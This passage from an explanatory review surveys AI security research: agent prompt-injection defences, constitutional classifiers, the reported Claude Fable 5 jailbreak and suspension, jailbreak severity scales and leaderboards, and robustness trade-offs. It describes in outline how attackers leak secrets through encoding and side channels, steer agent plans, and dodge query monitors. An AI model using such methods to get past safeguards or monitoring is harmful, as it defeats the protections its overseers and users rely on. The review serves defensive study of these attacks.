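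With no network access, the agent caused no harm but completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. Allowing uploads to the approved service restored the useful work but also let the secrets out. The researchers then blocked any message containing a complete line from the secret file. This kept all the useful work, but partial and encoded secrets still got through, as they could with the output filter that Deep and colleagues tested. A stricter rule that accepted only the exact expected report stopped both attacks in a small follow-up, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. Ignoring formatting fixed this in the four runs they tried.

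Policies are harder to write for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write a plan with branches for every situation it predicts. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

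An attacker still cannot add actions to this plan, but misleading content on the screen can send the agent down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which fixes in advance what each branch may do and checks the agent's web requests and tool calls against those limits.

### If information leaks through side channels

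CaMeL's policies work only if the interpreter tracks every way a secret can influence a result. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in this tracking. In one, a program changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is below a certain amount. If the program makes the change, CaMeL marks the variable as depending on the balance. If it doesn't, the variable stays marked as public, even though its unchanged value also reveals something about the balance.

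The other gap is in how CaMeL retries failed plans, using a loop that runs outside the interpreter and does not track secrets. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one amount from about a million.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative interpreter and used the proof checker Lean to prove that private data cannot affect what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, practises its plan in a simulated environment before acting in the real one, so failed attempts reveal nothing. Before the agent reads anything, the plan can also specify particular untrusted data that the agent may act on. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, with its protections always on.

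Attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both involving the forged payment instructions. These were AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack could not have worked against any agent that kept to a plan written in advance. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the score, but it does not cover cases where the agent's plan relies on a document that turns out to be forged.

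### Other designs and tests from 2026

Several other systems enforce rules outside the model. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. Singh and Srinivasa cite revised results in which it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded in five trials of each of its policies, whereas all five succeeded when the only defence was a warning in the prompt. With so few trials, the true attack success rate under each policy could still be as high as 45%.

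CoDA, the design in *Only What You've Signed up For*, fixes its policy before the agent reads untrusted data. Unlike most of the other defences, it has faced an adaptive attacker, who could query the defended agent and refine each injection. The attacker's success rate stayed at 0% on all four groups of AgentDojo tasks, though the agent completed moderately fewer tasks in three of them. But the researchers supplied ideal policies, so the test does not show how well CoDA would work with policies written by ordinary users or by a model.

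None of these results comes from a product in everyday use. The closest is a follow-up by Singh and Srinivasa, who combined SafeAgents, an existing tool that screens an agent's proposed actions, with OpenShell, an existing tool that restricts what a running program can reach. In the 68 valid runs, OpenShell stopped the harmful actions that SafeAgents had missed. The researchers then let a separate program deliver approved messages so that harmless uploads would work again, but it also delivered encoded secrets.

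## Claude Fable 5 and the safeguards on frontier language models

Limiting what an agent can do doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful. If someone asks a model how to make nerve gas, there is no payment to block or recipient to check, so the developer has to recognise the request or the reply as dangerous. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, smaller models that screen users' messages and the main model's replies.

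Nasr and colleagues got past several published filters most of the time, and Anthropic does not claim that its own filters are unbreakable. The company tries to make serious jailbreaks so hard to find that few attackers succeed. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its release, in response to a report of a jailbreak. The dispute that followed was largely about how much an imperfect safeguard matters.

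### What the classifiers assume about attackers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) assumes an attacker without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This attacker needs detailed answers to nearly every question along the way and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a single leaked answer is of little use. The main danger under this threat model is a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain.

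The researchers illustrate the point with a simple model of a project with many steps. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation probably overstates the protection, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on similar ones. The model also doesn't cover an expert who lacks only one piece of information.

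### How Anthropic trains them

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. Training has these steps:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
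2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents new attacks.
3. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations, so that the classifiers learn not to block them.
4. They train one language model to judge prompts and another to judge replies.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the main model answers. The output classifier works while the reply is appearing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops at the first token t for which

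$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) > \tau,$$

where x₁ to x_t are the tokens so far and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies and more harmless ones. A long reply also gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to cut the reply off.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. They had to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

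Nine of the 113 reports met that standard on more than six of the ten questions, but none met it on all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions.

In one reported attack that had seemed completely successful, the output classifier had flagged the harmful replies, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

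The researchers then ran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against four versions of the system:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Safety training | 14 |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2 |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5 |

Even the model with no safeguards gave useful answers only 16% of the time, probably because the attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that the answers no longer addressed the original questions. Safety training stopped few of the attacks that worked on that model. The two classifiers cut the success rate by a factor of 28 compared with safety training alone.

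This prototype was too strict for commercial use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system for chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. In an automated test with unfamiliar attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. Compared with a system without classifiers, it refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. However, the evidence for this second system was much weaker because the human attackers had worked on the first.

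### Cheaper classifiers and harder tests

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people test systems that were practical to run. They replaced the separate input check with an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of a reply together with the prompt that produced it. This was more robust but needed more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier.

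In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of signals that the main model already computes as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. The researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block a harmless reply.

In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. The last column shows the computing power used relative to the older design, which is set at 100.

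| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

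The final system refused one ordinary request in 2,000, and about 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. It also had the lowest measured rate of vulnerabilities, but only one was found, which is too little evidence to rank the system reliably. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8 per 100,000, above the rate measured for the oldest design. The large fall in cost is much better established than this ranking.

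A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that expert attackers find. No participant in the programme for the two-stage system without a probe found a jailbreak that got nearly fully detailed answers to every question, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that his team has similarly broken every system it tested. But the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, he says in *State of Jailbreaks*. Needing seven hours of expert work would stop a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

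Researchers had also found that the complicated jailbreaks needed to beat strong safeguards tend to make a model less capable, which would give some protection even after a successful attack. That protection may not last. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Daniel Zhu and others, May 2026) found that sophisticated jailbreaks reduce the strongest models' abilities only slightly, according to a summary on PulseAugur.

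### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to the public. It was trained to refuse dangerous requests and had cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic analyzed its usage afterward for signs of misuse.

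Defenders and attackers often make the same cybersecurity requests, which is also why the claims of permission in Cisco Talos' logs were hard to judge. Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block |
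| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, though some mistakes occur |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores danger from 0 to 100, all harmful requests score at least 70, and a jailbreak can lower a score by up to 20. A threshold of 65 stops undisguised harmful requests but lets through some disguised ones, which can score as low as 50. A threshold of 45 stops both but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 45 and 65.

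This is the continuity argument again, and it has the same gap, since nobody has proved a limit on how far a jailbreak can lower the score. A jailbreak that lowered it by 40 would get past either threshold.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model and expected the extra refusals to frustrate users. It has described this drawback but has not given a false positive rate for the cybersecurity classifiers. The 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured can't be used as an estimate, because it comes from weapons classifiers, and far more people ask for help with code than with anything related to nerve agents.

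### The suspension

On the day of the release, Davies said that the UK institute had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the team had obtained malicious answers to single questions within hours of getting access. After two more days, it could sometimes make the model carry out several malicious steps as an agent.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, contacted administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, about a separate jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

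Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the US and some of Anthropic's own staff, from accessing either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

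The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter to Anthropic, cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Claude Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

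### Whether the bypass was minor

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

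AiNews' *Anthropic Fable 5 shutdown raises questions about U.S. AI oversight* cites an Ars Technica report that officials were worried about a jailbreak of classifiers covering chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the problem as isolated. An administration official added that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

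Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions. Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)* (2026), which relies on second-hand accounts, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials the researchers had obtained information "that could be used in cyberattacks". It also quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who called the source of the warning a "highly credible trusted partner".

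Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, gave the most detailed outside opinion after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask, and models need to answer such questions for defence to keep up with attack. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

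Anthropic has the better case on the harm done by the reported outputs. If eight other models can write the same code, an attacker gains almost nothing by getting it from Fable 5. The comparison is weaker evidence of what the technique could have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5 would have outperformed those models. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials who had to decide within a day could not easily have checked it.

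The UK institute's result was a better reason for concern than Amazon's because it involved malicious answers and actions over several steps. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the UK result influenced the order. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as of June 30.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem because they limited who could use the model, and an American attacker could have used the bypass just as well as a foreign one.

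The repair made Fable 5 less useful and, at least on Anthropic's own account of the bypass, brought little direct gain in safety. The model now refuses more ordinary programming requests in order to block something the company considers routine defensive work. The 99% figure covers one known technique, and fixed tests of that kind proved misleading for the published defences in "Defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, tested again by stronger attackers".

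### Grading jailbreaks by severity

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

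- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

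The total of the four scores determines the level. Assessors may then raise the level, for example if the jailbreak exposed one critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. The same output today would give an attacker no added capability, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

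By this standard, Amazon's bypass would be at level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's side of the argument. That is reasonable for judging how much danger a particular output adds, but it can mislead in other ways. If a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would fall to level 0 that day, even though the world would have become more dangerous. The first report of a jailbreak may also show only a small part of what it can do, so an early score could be too low.

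0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different scale, from 0 to 10, that gives 40% of the weight to how many models and vendors a technique affects. The rest depends on how well the technique transfers between subjects and how dangerous the resulting outputs are. These criteria do not include a comparison with existing tools, so a technique that extracts widely known information from every model could still score well above zero.

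In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria.

A common scale doesn't settle who applies it or what developers do with the result. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers seem to respond more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme that lets anyone report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with the company, but Anthropic doesn't pay for the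 reports. The article calls for a similar channel for weapons-related jailbreaks.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, compares safeguards by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get past them. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were generated at random and 500 were chosen by an experienced attacker. The targets were 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

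The researchers first tried each attack on a few requests, then ran the full test only on the promising ones. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
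| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The cheapest single domain to attack was cybersecurity on Grok 4.5, at $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Expertise mattered even more than money. 77% of the attacks the expert chose were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of randomly chosen attacks.

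The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound based on a test that found no universal jailbreaks. If 0.3% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, a sample of 1,000 would contain none only 5% of the time. The true share is probably lower, which means an attacker would need more than 300 tries on average to find one. A larger test that also found none would raise the bound even if the model stayed the same, so the figure partly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did.

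Timm and colleagues also set a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Its first version requires that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, such as separate input and output filters and monitors that check a model's reasoning. The standard identifies models that are behind the state of the art, but doesn't guarantee that the rest are secure.

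FAR.AI argues that the weakest model matters most, because an attacker refused by one model can try another company's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did even worse than Grok in a separate FAR.AI test. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for the leaderboard.

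FAR.AI used only attacks fixed in advance, leaving out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The test covered chat but not agents. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the results don't show how well the version that Amazon attacked would have done.

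The automatic grader also missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human judgement, while wrongly counting only 2.3% of failures as successes. If it made these errors at the same rate for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology it missed 33%, so at that rate even an attack that always worked would fall short. The researchers found ten universal biological jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3, so the error rate must vary between attacks. Even so, finding none for Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that its biological safeguards are sound.

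### Success rates per attempt

Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often a single attempt at a jailbreak works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological misuse, which include attacks spread over several messages. These are its results for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons (% of attempts) | Biological weapons (% of attempts) |
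|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Gray Swan also runs public contests. In one held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once, so skill varied widely among them.

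None of these figures is directly comparable with FAR.AI's, because a break in Gray Swan's tests may yield only one harmful answer, whereas FAR.AI looked for techniques that work on most requests in a domain. A model could have a low attack success rate per attempt and still have a universal jailbreak that one expert knows how to use. It could also give harmful answers often, but not enough of them for a novice to complete a harmful task.

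The contest also counts every message as an attempt, so an approach that always works but takes ten messages has a success rate of only 10%. A rate per attempt is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker can make, as discussed in "How much robustness is enough".

FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's misuse tests count only successful attacks, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect result on both. Anthropic's prototype from 2025, with its 44% refusal rate, would probably have scored very well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques.

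## How much robustness is enough

Anyone who deploys a model has to decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection. Researchers disagree, partly because they have different attackers in mind. Two calculations narrow the disagreement. One shows how common attacks must be before a robust model is worth its lower accuracy, and the other shows how a small failure rate adds up when an attacker keeps trying.

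### When robust training pays

Suppose that a robust classifier is c percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one on untouched inputs and r points more accurate on attacked ones. If attackers supply a share q of all inputs, switching to the robust classifier loses (1 − q)c points and gains qr. The switch raises overall accuracy when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

The CIFAR-10 model that did best under the standard attacks got 75.3% of attacked images right, but it was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on untouched images. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model is more accurate overall once attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs. On ImageNet, the most robust model was 12.2 points less accurate on untouched images and got 62.12% of attacked images right, so the threshold is about 16%.

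These thresholds assume that attackers stay within the threat model. If they don't, and r falls to 20, the CIFAR-10 threshold rises to about 23%. If r falls to 4.4, the accuracy one of Dai and colleagues' networks had when the attacker could also warp the image, the threshold is 57%. An email filter might see that much hostile traffic, but most services would not.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) compares three real models in this way. An operator who preferred a defended model called ALP to an undefended one would have to believe that attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the stated threat model. (The similarity to the CIFAR-10 figure is a coincidence.) The third model was never the best choice, although it was more accurate than ALP on untouched inputs and more robust than the undefended model.

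Suppose one model gets 90% of untouched inputs and 0% of attacked inputs right, a second gets 84% and 25%, and a third gets 80% and 60%. The first model is the most accurate overall until attackers supply about 14% of inputs, and the third is the most accurate from then on. At that point, both are about 77% accurate and the second is about 76% accurate, so the second model, which is moderately robust, is never the best choice in this example.

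The rule also treats all errors as equally costly. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the example of a system that approves a loan by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes c/(c + kr). With k = 10, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops from 7% to 0.8%, and with k = 100 the robust model is the better choice if attackers supply at least one input in 1,300. So the cost of an attack can matter far more than a few points of accuracy.

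Estimating r is harder, because it depends on what attackers choose to do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, since the viewers don't mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

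They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. The robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Robust training therefore makes this attack more likely to succeed. With ten random images, the attacker has a 48% chance of causing an error in the robust model, compared with 5% in the ordinary one.

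Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with the others on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He also thought it usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is either never or always present, which is a good reason to estimate q, though few operators have the records to do so.

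### Repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In Gray Swan's chemical weapons tests, 1.4% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. At that rate, 100 attacks would have about a 76% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
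| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a model is made ten times as robust, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes an hour of expert work, but not if a program can make attempts for a cent each.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose that 14% of attackers know a technique that works one time in ten, and the rest know nothing useful. The average success rate is still 1.4%, but after 100 attempts each, only about 14% of the attackers have succeeded, compared with 76% if attempts were independent. Gray Swan's November 2026 contest was closer to this uneven case. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and 2.8% of all messages succeeded. If attempts were independent at that rate, fewer than one person in 200 would fail 200 times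 in a row, but about three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. Many probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill must explain much of the gap.

Correlation between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so a success rate measured on first attempts understates the danger.

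Banning accounts limits n. Suppose that p is 1.4% and the operator notices each failed attempt with probability b, then bans the account at once. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-b)}.$$

If the operator notices one failed attempt in ten, an attacker with one account has about a 12% chance of success. If it notices half of them, the chance is about 3%. Detection doesn't have to be very good to be useful. But an attacker who can open ten accounts raises the 12% chance to about 73%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

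Patching limits how long a successful technique stays useful. It works well against harms that build up over time, such as spam, because the operator can stop the attack after the first few successes. It does little against an attacker who needs only one answer, because the patch comes after the attacker has it.

### Managing the risk outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most applications may have no immediate need for a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or other measures handle them better. The 2023 version of their paper supports this with a break-even calculation, which assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model is exactly as accurate under attack as without one. If the ordinary model has accuracy A and a share p of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than Ap in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and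 1% attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

This is a special case of the rule c/(c + r). It is generous, since the best robust CIFAR-10 models lose about 20 points of accuracy under attack. Even so, it allows a loss of less than one point of clean accuracy, and those models lose about six.

Robust training also costs money. If it adds D to the cost of each prediction and lowers accuracy by z, the robust model pays for itself only when each error costs more than D/(Ap − z). Suppose training costs an extra $100,000, spread over 10 million predictions, so D is one cent. With accuracy A of 95%, an attack rate p of 2% and an accuracy loss of 0.9 points, Ap − z is 0.01, so an error has to cost more than a dollar. If the accuracy loss exceeds Ap, the robust model never pays for itself. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to over 1,000 times that of ordinary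 training. Standard adversarial training takes only about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, but their argument also holds at the lower figure.

They sort attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows, and recommend a robust model only where an attack could realistically succeed and no established technique deals with it. For example, a company can reduce the risk of poisoning by cryptographically signing its training data, and outsiders have less reason to evade a model that only employees use.

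This calculation is weakest in its estimate of the attack rate. An operator who sees few attacks may have few attackers, or may be missing the successful attacks. Sophisticated attacks may also become more frequent once a defence blocks the easy ones. The calculation is sound for a company that can measure its losses, as a bank can with fraud, but it is much less useful where the first serious attack would be a disaster.

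*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues for defending the whole system, because attackers usually need many queries and those queries are easy to notice. The researchers ran 100 trials each of two attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks. PGD had full access to the model, while the Square attack used only the model's outputs. Without monitoring, the attacker eventually won every trial. The researchers then added Blacklight, a detector that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm if a new query is too similar to one of them, and they counted any attacker who set off the alarm as having lost.

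| Attack | Wins in 100 trials against the ordinary network | Wins in 100 trials against the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 41 | 7 |
| Square attack | 24 | 13 |

The results for the Square attack are more realistic, since an attacker with full access to the model could run PGD on a private copy and never trigger an alarm. In both cases, adversarial training also made the detector more effective, because the attacker has to send more queries to a robust network, which gives the detector more chances to detect the attack. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining the two defences than for relying on monitoring alone.

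Attackers can hide their queries among harmless ones. When they sent 35 ordinary images between attack rounds, the number of successful attacks on the robust network rose to 25 with PGD and 23 with the Square attack, and with longer gaps Eykholt and colleagues report success rates close to 100%. This requires extra queries, and the attacker has to guess how far back the detector's memory goes. Attackers can also spread queries over several accounts, so the detector has to compare inputs from different users. Doing so caused no false alarms in a test on about 132,000 photographs and voice recordings, but all of those inputs were different, and real users sometimes send the same photo twice.

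Monitoring does nothing against an attack prepared elsewhere. In one case the study describes, researchers found that the email security company Proofpoint was attaching its spam model's scores to the emails it scanned. They collected enough scores to train a copy of the model and designed their evasions on it. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary if the attacker already has a working input, but they consider this situation less common than the research literature implies, because real systems often give an attacker little feedback. For instance, a nurse trying to fool a hospital's monitoring of patient records would normally have no way to query the model.

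### Defending against ordinary users first

*Is 99% Enough?*, a 2025 blog post by a researcher who designs jailbreaks, applies similar reasoning to language models. It argues that nobody will build a permanently unbeatable defence, and that developers should aim to put attacks beyond the reach of 99% of users, then focus on detecting successful attacks and responding to them quickly. In this view, research on attacks that need heavy computation is mainly useful for understanding how models work.

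This advice is sensible for most misuse, because most people who try a forbidden request will not spend days on it. But if a defense stops 99% of a service's 100 million users, the remaining million are likely to include those most determined to cause harm. One expert can also publish a jailbreak that any beginner can copy.

According to the post, a language model may be the wrong tool where a single failure would be intolerable. A hospital or bank can follow that advice by leaving the model out of a particular process. This is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, because users decide what to ask and a public release also gives access to someone who wants a nerve agent.

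### What worst-case tests can show

Nicholas Carlini, who led the 2019 guide to testing defences, argues for worst-case testing even where nobody is attacking. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by FAR.AI, he reasons that if someone trying to make a model fail cannot do it, the model will not fail by chance either. A developer worried that a model might happen to deceive its users could therefore learn a lot by hiring someone to try to make it deceive them.

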